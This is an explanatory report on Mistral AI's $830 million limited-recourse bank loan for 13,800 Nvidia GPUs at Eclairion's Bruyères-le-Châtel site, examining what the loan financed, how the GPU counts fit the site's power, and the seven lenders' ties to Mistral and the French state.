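# Mistral's $830 million loan for Nvidia GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel

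## What did Mistral borrow, and what was the money for?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops AI models and sells software and computing services built on them. On 30 March 2026 it announced its first loan, about $830 million from seven banks, to put 13,800 Nvidia GPUs into a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. GPUs are chips that do many calculations in parallel, and AI developers use them to train and run models. Another French company, Eclairion, owns the data center and leases space in it to Mistral. The loan therefore pays for computers and for running them, although several news outlets said it was for building a data center.

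### The company and its rented computers

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). The company is best known for open-weight models. It publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview of its largest open-weight model so far, which has a trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights at the end of the month, according to its *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release on 29 October.

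Open weights appeal to organizations that want to keep their data on their own premises, and these are Mistral's main customers. In September 2026, Mistral said in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC. It also supplies models to the French armed forces, as Mukherjee and Marchandon noted in their Reuters story on the loan.

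Mistral spent its first years renting compute, the capacity to run AI calculations, from cloud providers, companies that rent out computers in their own data centers. Its first contract with CoreWeave, an American company that mainly rents out GPU capacity, dates from 2023 and covered Nvidia's H100, according to CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*. Later contracts added the H200 and then the GB200, the direct predecessor of the GB300 that Mistral has now borrowed to buy. In December 2023 Google Cloud (2023) announced a non-exclusive agreement under which Mistral would test, build and scale up its models on Google's machines. Two months later Microsoft promised supercomputing capacity on Azure, its cloud service, for Mistral's flagship models. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs 1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) also names the French company Scaleway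 as one of Mistral's cloud providers.

How Mistral divided its work among these suppliers is not public. A CoreWeave customer story, written to sell the company's service, quotes Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, as saying that Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure", but it doesn't specify which models he meant. The Google and Microsoft agreements also covered model development. Much of the training probably ran on CoreWeave's infrastructure.

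By the time of the loan, Mistral needed GPUs for customers as well as for its own research. In June 2025 it had launched a service that rents GPUs to other organizations, with or without Mistral's software, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) promised customers access to tens of thousands of them.

### The announcement of 30 March 2026

In a short statement on the loan, reproduced by the journalist Chowdhry in *Mistral AI*, Mistral said it was raising $830 million "to operate" its data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel. It said the money would finance 13,800 GB300 GPUs, which would bring the data center's powered capacity to 44 megawatts (MW). Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*, put the sum at €722 million. Mukherjee and Marchandon gave the planned start as the second quarter of 2026, already later than Mistral had first planned.

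Along with the loan, Mistral set a target of 200 MW across Europe by the end of 2027. Bruyères-le-Châtel would supply a little over a fifth of that. A second site, in Sweden, is to supply more, and there too Mistral will install its equipment in another company's data centers.

GPUs at such a site are used for training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its weights after each batch, which can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or perform tasks. The developer schedules training in large blocks, while inference follows demand from hour to hour. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, wrote that the GPUs would train models for Mistral and its customers and would also provide inference. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, added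 that Mistral would make capacity available to Nvidia.

The industry measures data centers in megawatts because electricity usually limits what a site can hold. Nearly all the power a GPU draws turns into heat, so each additional rack needs cooling as well as electricity. Megawatts also allow comparisons across generations of hardware, which GPU counts do not, because a newer GPU does more work and draws more power than an older one. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so machines that drew 44 MW continuously for a year would consume about 385,000 megawatt-hours. Desmarais (2026), in *Europe needs AI cloud infrastructure*, described 44 MW as one and a half times more than a traditional data center uses, but gave no figure for the traditional one.

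Laurent described the 44 MW as IT power, meaning what the computers themselves draw. Cooling and electrical losses add to that. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Eclairion's president, Sabatino (2023), gave a target of less than 1.30 for the yearly average in a presentation of the company's site. At a PUE of 1.30, 44 MW of computing would need about 57 MW from the grid.

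It is also unclear whether the 44 MW refers to the site or the whole company. Mistral wrote of "our powered capacity", which could be a total for the company. FCC Singapore's *AI Infrastructure Company Secures $830M Debt Financing to Scale Data Center Capacity*, a shortened version of the announcement, assigned the figure to the site. Laurent pointed out that Mistral had not said how much of the 44 MW the new GPUs would use. Dividing 44 MW by the number of new GPUs gives 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, but that figure means little if some of the power feeds other machines.

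### What kind of loan it is

Until March 2026, Mistral had raised its outside money by selling shares (equity), more than $3 billion in total by The Next Web's count. Shareholders own part of the company. It has no date by which it must repay them, and they profit only if it pays dividends or its shares rise in value. Lenders own no part of the company, so taking on debt leaves existing shareholders' stakes intact. But the company must pay interest and repay the sum lent, the principal, on agreed dates, even in a bad year.

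Linklaters described the loan as Europe's first limited-recourse financing for GPU infrastructure. In this kind of loan, the banks expect repayment mainly from the income and assets of one project and have only restricted claims on the company behind it. With an ordinary corporate loan, an unpaid bank can claim against the whole company, including assets unrelated to the loan's purpose.

Banks have long lent in this way for power stations and toll roads. A bank that lends to a wind farm studies the wind, the turbines and the contract for selling the electricity, and cares less about the developer's other business. A bank that lends for GPUs similarly needs to know who will pay to use them, for how long, and how much the GPUs would sell for if those customers left.

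It is not known how "limited" the banks' claims on Mistral are. Neither law firm has said which claims the banks kept, and Laurent reported that Mistral had not disclosed the terms. Gide did say that the loan has two parts, one in dollars and a much smaller one in euros.

### A data center, or the machines inside it?

Accounts differ on whether Mistral borrowed the money to build a data center or to buy chips. The Next Web wrote in its headline that Mistral was borrowing "to build its own AI data centre". SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) reported that Mistral would use the funds to build a data center in a Paris suburb, and CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* reported much the same. Quartz wrote more loosely that the money would fund a new data center. Mukherjee and Marchandon wrote that Mistral had borrowed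 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, as did Tech.eu's *Mistral secures first debt raise of $830M* (2026).

The two law firms are better sources because they worked on the contracts, on opposite sides. Gide wrote that the loan "will contribute to funding" Mistral's acquisition of the GPUs and the development of its computing capacity at the site. Linklaters wrote that it finances the "installation, operation and maintenance" of the Nvidia equipment. Both firms were advertising their own work, which is a reason to discount words like "landmark", but they had no reason to leave out a building if the loan was also financing one. Their descriptions are consistent with each other and with Mistral's own phrase, "to operate". Neither firm has published a breakdown, so the share of the $830 million that goes to hardware is unknown.

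Eclairion, a colocation company, owns and runs the data center and rents out powered and cooled space for customers' own machines. DCD's trade-press report *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster* (February 2025) described a four-hectare site offering up to 60 MW in separate modules. Eclairion had opened it the year before, and the investment firm Tikehau Capital had by then put €160 million into the company. Mistral signed a multi-year agreement to become a tenant. On the day of the loan, a DCD story republished as BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026) reported that Mistral would install its hardware in Eclairion's data center.

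Even Mistral's partners still use the looser wording. In June 2026 Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is building" a 44 MW data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The phrase is defensible, because people in the industry often use "data center" for the computers as well as the building around them, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what the banks financed.

Mistral, or a company it controls, owns the machines but leases the building. Eclairion and its investors paid for the halls and the electrical plant, and Mistral pays them rent for both. Revenue from the GPUs has to cover that rent, among other costs, before anything is left for the banks. The banks have therefore lent against the machines, although headlines suggest they lent against a data centre. A GPU competes with faster successors from the year after its release, whereas a building with a large grid connection can house successive generations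 of computers. However, the machines can be moved to another site if the lease ends or the landlord fails, at some cost and with weeks of lost use.

### The loan per GPU

The $830 million loan works out to about $60,100 for each of the 13,800 GPUs. This figure is convenient for comparing loans, but the actual cost of a GPU could be higher or lower.

Some of the loan pays for things other than GPUs. Nvidia sells the GB300 mostly in racks of 72 GPUs that work as a single machine. CoreWeave described the GB200 version as having 36 conventional processors alongside the 72 GPUs, fast links joining them, and a further network connecting the racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, Mistral's order comes to about 192 racks, and the loan works out to about $4.3 million per rack. If Linklaters' description is complete, the loan also has to cover installation and some of the running costs, so the hardware itself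 would cost less than $60,100 per GPU.

Gide's word "contribute", however, suggests that the loan may not have paid for the whole purchase, and lenders commonly want the borrower to put in money of its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, according to SiliconANGLE. At that rate, 44 MW would cost $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion, about three times the loan. The comparison is crude, because Huang's range may include buildings and power supply, which Eclairion provided here, and some of the 44 MW may belong to machines that Mistral financed in another way. Still, the difference makes it plausible that the banks paid for only part of the project. Mistral has not said how much it added.

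Sources differ on whether 13,800 is the number of GPUs. SiliconANGLE wrote of 13,800 GB300 "chips", each combining one conventional processor with two GPUs. That would mean 27,600 GPUs and a loan of about $30,100 for each. Mistral and both law firms wrote "13,800 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs", which supports the higher loan figure per GPU.

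## What is installed at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and is it running?

Mistral received its first GB300 machines in December 2025 and had the older GB200s in production two months later. It is unclear how many of each are at Bruyères-le-Châtel, because the published counts add up to more GPUs than 44 MW could run. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that all 13,800 GPUs covered by the loan are in service.

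### Eclairion's platforms

Eclairion belongs to High Performance Capital, or HPC Group, an investment firm that started in hospitality. Omnes, another investment firm, backed Patrice Cavalier in launching Eclairion after they worked together on a co-living project, according to Omnes' *How Eclairion paved the way for tomorrow's data centers* (2026). Tikehau Capital invested €110 million of its €160 million in November 2023 and the other €50 million in February 2025, as Mistral was moving in, DCD reported.

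Eclairion put up steel platforms in the open air and places containers on them, each one a small data center, whereas most data centers are large buildings with rows of racks inside. Raising the containers makes it easier to run power and cooling to them and leaves room underneath for other equipment. When a customer replaces its hardware, Eclairion can reuse the old container elsewhere. A DCD journalist visited the site in April 2025 and described it in a feature that also ran as BeBeez's *Vive la révolution* (2025). Four platforms of 2,500 square meters each stood empty on a long, narrow plot, less than 100 meters from an artists' retreat in the grounds of a château. The carmaker Renault had already used the demonstration container on the site for crash testing.

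Containers also let Eclairion increase its spending as customers sign contracts, because it builds modules on demand, according to Omnes' partner for the investment.

The site has to handle unusually dense equipment. A GB300 rack draws about 120 to 130 kilowatts (kW) and relies entirely on liquid cooling, according to Weights & Biases' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Eclairion's modules accept racks of 30 to 200 kW, according to DCD, so they can handle a GB300 rack. Crews connect each container on arrival to a liquid cooling system beside the platforms. During the April 2025 visit, workers were digging out tarmac under one platform because the transformers for Mistral's GPUs were 30 centimeters bigger than older models and would not otherwise fit.

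Cooling may also use a lot of water. In the 2023 presentation that gave Eclairion's efficiency target, Sabatino set a ceiling of 0.35 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing for a design with evaporative coolers. At a constant 44 MW, that would allow about 135 million liters a year. Eclairion has not said whether Mistral's cluster uses evaporative coolers.

The site attracted Mistral mainly because of its electricity supply. When Eclairion started in 2021, it had 10 MW available, enough for ten containers of the size it then planned. By April 2025 it was preparing to supply 40 MW through two dedicated substations run by Enedis, a French grid operator. "Mistral will take all the power we have," said Charles Huot, Eclairion's head of development, although Mistral would occupy only two of the four platforms. Eclairion expected another 60 MW by 2027 from RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network,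 and planned to offer it to other customers.

### What Mistral planned and what arrived

The companies reached their agreement in summer 2024, before either had publicly announced it. The French government had contacted data center operators to find a site for Mistral so that it would not have to go elsewhere in Europe. "No one else in France could find 40MW in 2025," Huot said. He had an interest in saying so, but a shortage of sites with available power would explain why Mistral chose a young company that had never hosted a cluster of this size.

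Mistral announced the project in February 2025, during the AI summit that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Eclairion then disclosed that it would host the project and that a third company, Fluidstack, would help. Fluidstack is a cloud provider founded in Britain that assembles and runs large GPU clusters for AI developers. In March, Fluidstack (2025) announced that it would build Mistral an "18k GPU cluster", which it called Europe's largest. In the press release, also carried in AIwire's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France for Mistral* (2025), Fluidstack promised a first part by summer 2025 and more through the rest of the year. It did not name the GPU model, but DCD later reported that the 18,000 GPUs were GB200s.

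The project fell behind this schedule, but not by as much as the start date in the loan announcement suggests. In April 2025 Eclairion expected the GPUs in June and a working data center before the end of the year. Mistral has since published dates of its own in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, a sales page for its computing service:

| Date | What happened, by Mistral's account |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mistral approves the idea of its own cloud and starts buying equipment |
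| June 2025 | Public launch in Paris |
| July 2025 | GB200 racks arrive |
| December 2025 | GB300s arrive; an early version of the software runs on the GB200s |
| February 2026 | GB200s in production |
| March 2026 | First outside customers |

If these are the machines Eclairion was waiting for, they arrived a month late. Getting them into production took another seven months, which accounts for most of the delay. But the page doesn't give the location of any of the racks. It describes Mistral's cloud as a whole, so some of the equipment could be in another data center.

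Mistral had taken delivery of GB200s eight months before the loan and was already using them, so it was adding GB300s to an existing fleet, although it may have cut its original GB200 order to do so. This is often described as a switch to GB300s. On the day of the loan, the DCD story that BeBeez carried inferred that Mistral had delayed the project and "opted for the newer generation" of hardware instead. That was a reasonable reading of the announcement, which mentioned only GB300s.

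The newer rack is better for training and serving large models. It has 50% more of the fast memory attached to the GPUs than a GB200 rack, according to *Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories*, a post by the American GPU cloud company Lambda. A model's weights have to sit in that memory while it runs, so the extra memory lets a rack hold a bigger model or serve more users at once.

GB300s began to arrive in December, about three months before Mistral announced the loan. Mistral may have paid for them with cash from its shareholders and later repaid itself from the loan, or its suppliers may have given it time to pay. The December machines may also have been a separate purchase. The wording of the announcement is consistent with any of these.

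### Did Fluidstack leave, and was the loan a rescue?

Fluidstack has probably left the Bruyères-le-Châtel project. On 18 March 2026, twelve days before Mistral announced the loan, Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had dropped a planned one-gigawatt data center at Bosquel, in northern France, with a budget of about €10 billion. Bloomberg also reported that Fluidstack had left a second project with Mistral and Eclairion, south of Paris, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). Bruyères-le-Châtel is the only known project that fits this description.

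This account is second-hand, since The Energy Mag was summarizing another outlet's reporting, but the surrounding facts support it. Fluidstack had won much larger work in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement with the AI company Anthropic to build data centers in New York and Texas. Laurent noted that Mistral named no industrial partners when it announced the loan, although Fluidstack had featured prominently a year earlier.

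Little evidence supports the further claim, made in some social media posts, that Mistral borrowed the money to rescue a project Fluidstack had abandoned. Twelve days is far too short to arrange a loan of this kind. Linklaters described a "bespoke" structure that needed careful risk analysis, and its lawyers had to examine the project for seven banks. Mistral had also begun buying equipment for its own cloud in April 2025, the month after Fluidstack's announcement, and GB300s were arriving by December.

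Fluidstack's withdrawal may still partly explain the loan. The company may have withdrawn months before Bloomberg reported it, and its 2025 press release didn't make clear who would own the GPUs. If Fluidstack was going to buy them and rent them to Mistral, its exit would have left Mistral to find the money itself, and the loan would have provided part of it. Contracts or dated statements from either company could settle the matter, but neither has published any.

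Scaleway's role is even less certain. In the September 2025 feature, DCD wrote that Scaleway, a French cloud provider owned by the telecoms group Iliad, would supply Mistral's hardware at the Eclairion site. In February 2026, in the story republished by BeBeez, DCD still listed a 40 MW cluster with Scaleway among Mistral's projects, but it mentioned Eclairion and Fluidstack separately, as if they were part of a different project. By the day of the loan, DCD reported that the status of the Scaleway deal was undisclosed and that it had asked Mistral for comment.

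Scaleway's hardware plans give reason to doubt that it ever supplied the GB200s. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU cloud providers, found that Scaleway was still planning its first Blackwell machines. Scaleway intended to buy boards for conventional servers and had no plans for full GB200 racks. In June 2026 Nvidia reported that Scaleway was offering the B300, which fits that plan. Scaleway could have acted as an intermediary for equipment it didn't offer its own customers, but the evidence for Fluidstack's role in the original cluster is much stronger, because Fluidstack and Eclairion both announced it.

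### Do the GPU counts fit into 44 MW?

In the same June 2026 post, Nvidia wrote that Mistral's first deployment was "already operational with 18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems". The loan covers 13,800 GB300s, which would bring the total to 31,800 GPUs. Rack power gives a rough test of whether they could all be running at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

The table below estimates power demand by dividing each GPU count into racks of 72 and multiplying the number of racks by 120 to 130 kW, the range Weights & Biases gave for a GB300 rack. It uses the same range for GB200 racks, on the assumption that they draw about as much. The totals leave out storage, the network between racks and the cooling plant, so real demand would be somewhat higher if every rack ran at full load.

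| Equipment | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 13,800 GB300 GPUs | 192 | 23–25 MW |
| 18,000 GB200 GPUs | 250 | 30–33 MW |
| Both | 442 | 53–57 MW |
| 13,800 GB300 units of two GPUs each | 384 | 46–50 MW |

Either group of GPUs fits within 44 MW on its own, but the two together exceed it by at least 9 MW. That gap is too large for a rough estimate of power per rack to explain.

The containers lead to a similar result. The April 2025 plan gave Mistral 66 containers, each with 20 racks and a 600 kW supply. That averages 30 kW per rack, so a container could run four GPU racks at full load, or at most five, and its other racks would have to hold equipment that draws little power. At four per container, 250 GB200 racks would need 63 containers, close to the 66 planned, so the original 18,000 GPUs would have filled Mistral's two platforms. Another 192 racks would need 48 more containers and much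 more electricity than the 40 MW Eclairion had at the time.

Nvidia's 18,000 "systems" are most likely GPUs. They cannot be racks, because 18,000 racks would draw more than two gigawatts. The 2025 plan also gives the figure as 18,000, so Nvidia may have repeated the planned number without checking how many GB200s Mistral had installed. Or Mistral may run some or all of the GPUs elsewhere. That would explain why Nvidia's post describes the first deployment as finished but the 44 MW data center as still under construction.

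Mistral may also have changed part of the original order. If it took 4,200 GB200s and then 13,800 GB300s, it would have 18,000 GPUs in 250 racks, which would fit both the site and the old total. No source reports such a split, and the only evidence for it is weak: the 4,200 figure comes from subtracting 13,800 from 18,000.

The 13,800 GB300s need a little over half of the 44 MW, which partly answers Laurent's question about their share. That leaves 19 to 21 MW, enough to run between 10,500 and 12,500 GB200s if GPU racks used all of it. The real number would be lower, since storage and networking need power too. Mistral also said the purchase would "bring" its capacity to 44 MW, which implies that it had some capacity before.

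SiliconANGLE read the order as 13,800 units of two GPUs each. By the same arithmetic, those units would fill 384 racks and draw 46 to 50 MW, which is more than Mistral's entire stated capacity and would leave nothing for the GB200s. The low estimate exceeds that capacity only slightly, so the racks could fit if they ran below maximum power. Still, the power figures support the lawyers' count, and the loan almost certainly covers 13,800 single GPUs.

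The 66 containers would together draw 39.6 MW, nearly all of the 40 MW that Enedis was to supply, before counting any cooling outside the containers. If the computers alone draw 44 MW, as Laurent reported, Eclairion must have obtained more electricity since April 2025, or some of the machines must be at another site. Eclairion planned to expand beyond 100 MW, according to the 2025 press release, but it has not announced when any extra power arrived.

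### Is the financed cluster in service?

Linklaters expected the GPUs to be operational in the second quarter of 2026, while SiliconANGLE reported a start in the second half of the year. The later date is more plausible given Mistral's experience with the GB200s, which took seven months to go from delivery to production. At that pace, GB300s that arrived in December 2025 would have been ready in July 2026. Mistral could have been faster the second time because it had already written the software that runs the cluster, but the GB300s only began to arrive in December, and Mistral has not said when it received the last of them.

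Reports from around the deadline conflict. On 29 May 2026, W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) referred to "an existing 40 MW training site" at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Four days later, in a story BeBeez republished as *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026), DCD wrote that Eclairion was developing a site that "will host" Mistral's infrastructure. That sentence was background in an article about Eclairion's plans for a former power station near Lyon, and the journalist may have reused it from older coverage. Nvidia's post later in June named only GB200s as operational.

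Mistral's cloud page lists GB300s, along with GB200s and B300s, as hardware that customers can use. This is the best evidence that at least some GB300s are working, but the list doesn't include their number or location. It also includes GPUs of a type the loan does not mention, so a customer who rents from Mistral isn't necessarily using equipment that the banks paid for.

Part of the financed cluster is probably running. Mistral is unlikely to have left GPUs worth hundreds of millions of dollars switched off for a year after they started to arrive, while it was paying interest and advertising them to customers. But Mistral has not said whether all 192 racks are in service, or since when.

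## Who are the seven lenders, and what else ties them to Mistral?

Most of the seven banks already had other dealings with Mistral when they made the loan. Bpifrance and BNP Paribas owned shares in the company, and BNP Paribas and HSBC were customers. French public bodies control two of the lenders, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, but there is no public record of a state guarantee or subsidy for the loan. Crédit Agricole CIB and MUFG are not known to own shares in Mistral or to be its customers.

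### Did one bank lead?

Gide names seven lenders, five of which belong to French groups: Bpifrance, La Banque Postale, BNP Paribas, Natixis and Crédit Agricole CIB, the corporate and investment bank of the Crédit Agricole group. The other two are HSBC Continental Europe, which is the Paris-based subsidiary of London-based HSBC, and the Japanese bank MUFG.

The amount each bank lent is not public. Equal shares would be about $119 million, but banks that make a loan together, known as a syndicate, often lend different amounts. A syndicate usually has one or more lead arrangers, which negotiate the terms and recruit the other banks, and an agent, which collects the borrower's payments and passes them on. Neither law firm has named an arranger or an agent for this loan, and Mistral didn't name one in its statement.

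Law firms often name a loan's lead arrangers. In September 2026, Natixis and four other banks arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Zankore, a company building a GPU cloud in Southeast Asia. Mayer Brown (2026), which advised the lenders, listed all five as senior lead arrangers. Mistral's seven banks may also have shared the role.

Some websites name a lead lender anyway, but they disagree. AlgeriaTech (2026) wrote that Bpifrance led the group, while Rallies' *Mistral secures $830M debt to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips* said BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC and MUFG did. Neither gives evidence. The Next Web, following Reuters, had named the same four banks as examples of the seven, so Rallies probably changed "including" to "led by". The claim about Bpifrance may come from Mistral's own list, which puts it first, whereas Gide's list is alphabetical and starts with BNP Paribas.

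### Shareholders and customers

| Lender | Who controls it | Known ties to Mistral on 30 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bpifrance | French state and Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group | Shareholder; partner in a planned data center campus |
| BNP Paribas | Listed company | Shareholder; customer |
| HSBC Continental Europe | HSBC | Customer |
| La Banque Postale | La Poste, the French postal group | Probably testing Mistral's models |
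| Natixis | BPCE, a French cooperative banking group | BPCE uses Mistral's models alongside competitors' |
| Crédit Agricole CIB | Crédit Agricole, a French cooperative banking group | None known |
| MUFG Bank | Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group | None known |

Bpifrance and BNP Paribas both bought shares in December 2023, in a €385 million sale that valued Mistral at about $2 billion, according to Verdict's *Mistral AI raises nearly $415m*. Mistral still counted both among its investors in September 2026. The size of their stakes is not public.

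A shareholder that also lends can gain more than the interest, because the new GPUs may make its shares more valuable. The two roles would conflict if Mistral got into financial trouble. A lender might want to seize the GPUs and sell them while they still fetched a good price, whereas a shareholder would usually prefer to give the company more time.

Bpifrance has a further interest in Mistral's success as a GPU owner. It owns Campus IA together with Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. Campus IA is planning a data center campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris. The grid operator, RTE, agreed in January 2026 to supply a first stage of 240 MW by the end of 2027 and a second of 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The connection could eventually carry 1,400 MW, about thirty times Mistral's capacity after the loan. Filling the campus with GPUs would take far more money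 than the seven banks lent in March, so Bpifrance had reason to want a first loan that other lenders could copy.

BNP Paribas has been Mistral's customer longer than any other bank. Its trading division began experimenting with Mistral's models in September 2023, and BNP Paribas (2024) later signed a multi-year agreement covering the whole group. It was also a launch partner for Mistral's computing service in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*. That service was to run in a data center in Essonne, the département that includes Bruyères-le-Châtel, so BNP Paribas might rent GPUs it helped finance. BNP Paribas (2026) renewed its partnership for three years in May, two months after the loan, but promised only to "explore" the computing service. It had probably not committed to renting much capacity by then.

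HSBC became a Mistral customer in December 2025, four months before the loan. Its multi-year agreement lets it run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems, and HSBC said it planned to use them for tasks including analysing complex lending documents. La Banque Postale signed a three-year contract with Mistral five weeks after the loan. It had first tested the models for a year (La Banque Postale, 2026), so the test was probably still running, or had only just ended, when the bank agreed to lend. Like HSBC, it is installing the models on its own servers, at first for 5,000 employees.

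Natixis has a weaker connection. Its parent, Groupe BPCE, offers its 100,000 employees an AI assistant that uses models from Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Groupe BPCE, 2025). A bank is unlikely to lend a nine-figure sum to protect an arrangement in which Mistral is one of several suppliers.

These contracts gave the banks some knowledge of Mistral's products and managers, which probably made them easier to recruit as lenders. The contracts are poor evidence that the GPUs will earn enough to repay the loan, because HSBC and La Banque Postale run the models on their own machines. They pay Mistral for software and support and don't need space on its cluster.

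### The two lenders without known ties

Crédit Agricole is developing its own AI business. Its *Results for the second quarter and first half of 2026* (2026) described a €500 million program over three years and a new unit, Crédit Agricole Artificial Intelligence. The group's investment bank has long lent to energy and infrastructure projects, and a limited-recourse loan for GPUs is a natural extension of that work.

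MUFG already had experience lending against GPUs. In March 2026 it helped design and sell an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, one of Mistral's GPU suppliers. Latham & Watkins (2026) announced that loan the day after Mistral announced its own, and described it as the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating, meaning rating agencies considered default unlikely. MUFG was then a joint lead arranger of a $3.1 billion loan to CoreWeave in May and, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), of a $2.6 billion loan in August. The three loans total $14.2 billion, about seventeen times what Mistral borrowed.

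MUFG's links to Mistral are remote. In December 2025 MUFG (2025) agreed to invest in a fund of the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a consortium that includes Nvidia and MGX, two of the owners of Campus IA. For its own AI projects, MUFG chose the Japanese developer Sakana AI, in which it also holds shares. MUFG had no obvious reason to do Mistral a favor, and it knew the risks of GPU lending better than most banks. Its participation is the best public evidence that the loan made commercial sense, though the evidence would be stronger if MUFG's share of the loan were known.

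### Public ownership without a known guarantee

The French state and Caisse des Dépôts jointly control Bpifrance, the country's public investment bank. Caisse des Dépôts also owns most of La Poste, the parent of La Banque Postale, and the state owns the rest. Caisse des Dépôts (2026) lists both banks among its subsidiaries. Linklaters calls the lenders "seven commercial banks", which is imprecise at least for Bpifrance, because it has a public mission to finance French companies.

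A loan from a state-owned bank is not necessarily a subsidy, because the bank may charge what a private lender would and make a profit. A subsidy would give Mistral something the market would not, such as a grant or an unusually low interest rate. With a state guarantee, the banks would still lend the money, but the state would promise to cover some or all of their losses if Mistral failed to pay.

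European Union state aid rules also don't count public money as aid if a private investor would have provided it on the same terms. It is good evidence of this if private lenders put in substantial sums at the same time and on equal terms. Five lenders outside French public control joined the Mistral loan, which makes a hidden subsidy less likely, but it is not known whether all seven accepted the same terms. Gide put the dollar part at about $720 million and the euro part at about €94 million, but did not specify which banks provided each part.

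Neither the two law firms nor Mistral mentioned a state guarantee in their statements, but all three texts are short and promotional, so the omission doesn't prove there wasn't one. However, Linklaters presented the loan as a demonstration that banks can finance GPUs with limited recourse, which would have been misleading if the French state had promised to cover most of the losses. Every account of this loan that names Bpifrance's role describes it as a lender, though Bpifrance also guarantees other banks' loans to small companies as part of its normal business.

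Mistral does receive public support in other forms. The government helped it find the site, and in May 2026 Caisse des Dépôts announced that 19 of its subsidiaries, including Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, would jointly buy AI services and GPU capacity under an agreement with Mistral. The group was to start with almost 40,000 licenses and could expand to 100,000 users. Olivier Sichel, chief executive of Caisse des Dépôts, called support for French technology companies an essential mission and said it should be carried out through purchasing, particularly by public bodies. In August, Caisse des Dépôts was one of five organizations that bought multi-year units of computing capacity Mistral had not yet built (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*).

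Such purchases bring Mistral revenue, which makes all its lenders safer, including the two in the Caisse des Dépôts group. The purchases are not subsidies if the price is fair. An agreement among 19 organizations takes months to prepare, so those two banks may have known in March that it was coming, but whether they took it into account is unknown.

### Commercial confidence or industrial policy?

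In the statement that Chowdhry reproduced, Mistral said the support of seven banks "underscores their confidence in our vision". The claim has some merit, because lenders with restricted claims on the company have to examine the project closely, and MUFG and Crédit Agricole had no known stake in Mistral to protect. The existing relationships are also partly consistent with commercial confidence, since a bank that has used a company's products for two years knows more about it than one that hasn't.

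But policy and relationships probably influenced who joined. Six of the seven lenders are French banks or the French-based arm of a foreign bank, and the French state has a say in two of them. Linklaters described domestically owned GPU capacity as a "strategic imperative" for European governments and companies. No American bank took part, although Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan have arranged several of the largest loans secured by GPUs. Neither did Société Générale, a large French bank that listed financing for CoreWeave's Nvidia GPUs among its 2025 deals. It may have declined, or Mistral may never have asked.

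The sums were also small for banks of this size. HSBC had assets of $3.2 trillion in September 2025, and a seventh of the loan would be less than 0.004% of that. A large bank can make such a loan to keep a customer or to learn a new kind of lending, even if it has doubts about the return.

A bank can lend for both profit and political reasons, so the test is whether Mistral could have borrowed on the same terms from banks with no ties to it or the French state. The interest rate would be the best evidence. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, which was backed by strong customer contracts, cost 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. Its riskier $3.1 billion loan in May cost 4.50 points above SOFR. If Mistral paid close to the lower rate without similarly strong contracts, the banks were probably doing it a favor. A rate near the higher one would suggest they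 charged for the risk.

Each bank's share would also help show why the banks made the loan. A loan mostly from Bpifrance and La Banque Postale would look like industrial policy, while large shares for MUFG and Crédit Agricole would point toward a commercial decision. Strong demand from outside investors would also suggest a commercial decision. CoreWeave reported that investors offered more than it needed for the May loan, which let it cut the rate by half a percentage point. Mistral has reported nothing comparable.

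Later lending is a less direct test. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, is considering €1 billion for Mistral's GPUs in France and Sweden. The EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) gives an openly political reason, which is that European companies invest too little in AI computing because it is expensive and both future demand and the equipment's useful life are uncertain. The seven banks faced the same uncertainties in March, but outsiders cannot tell how much they charged Mistral for taking them on without the loan's price or the contracts.

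## What are the terms, and how does a loan against GPUs work?

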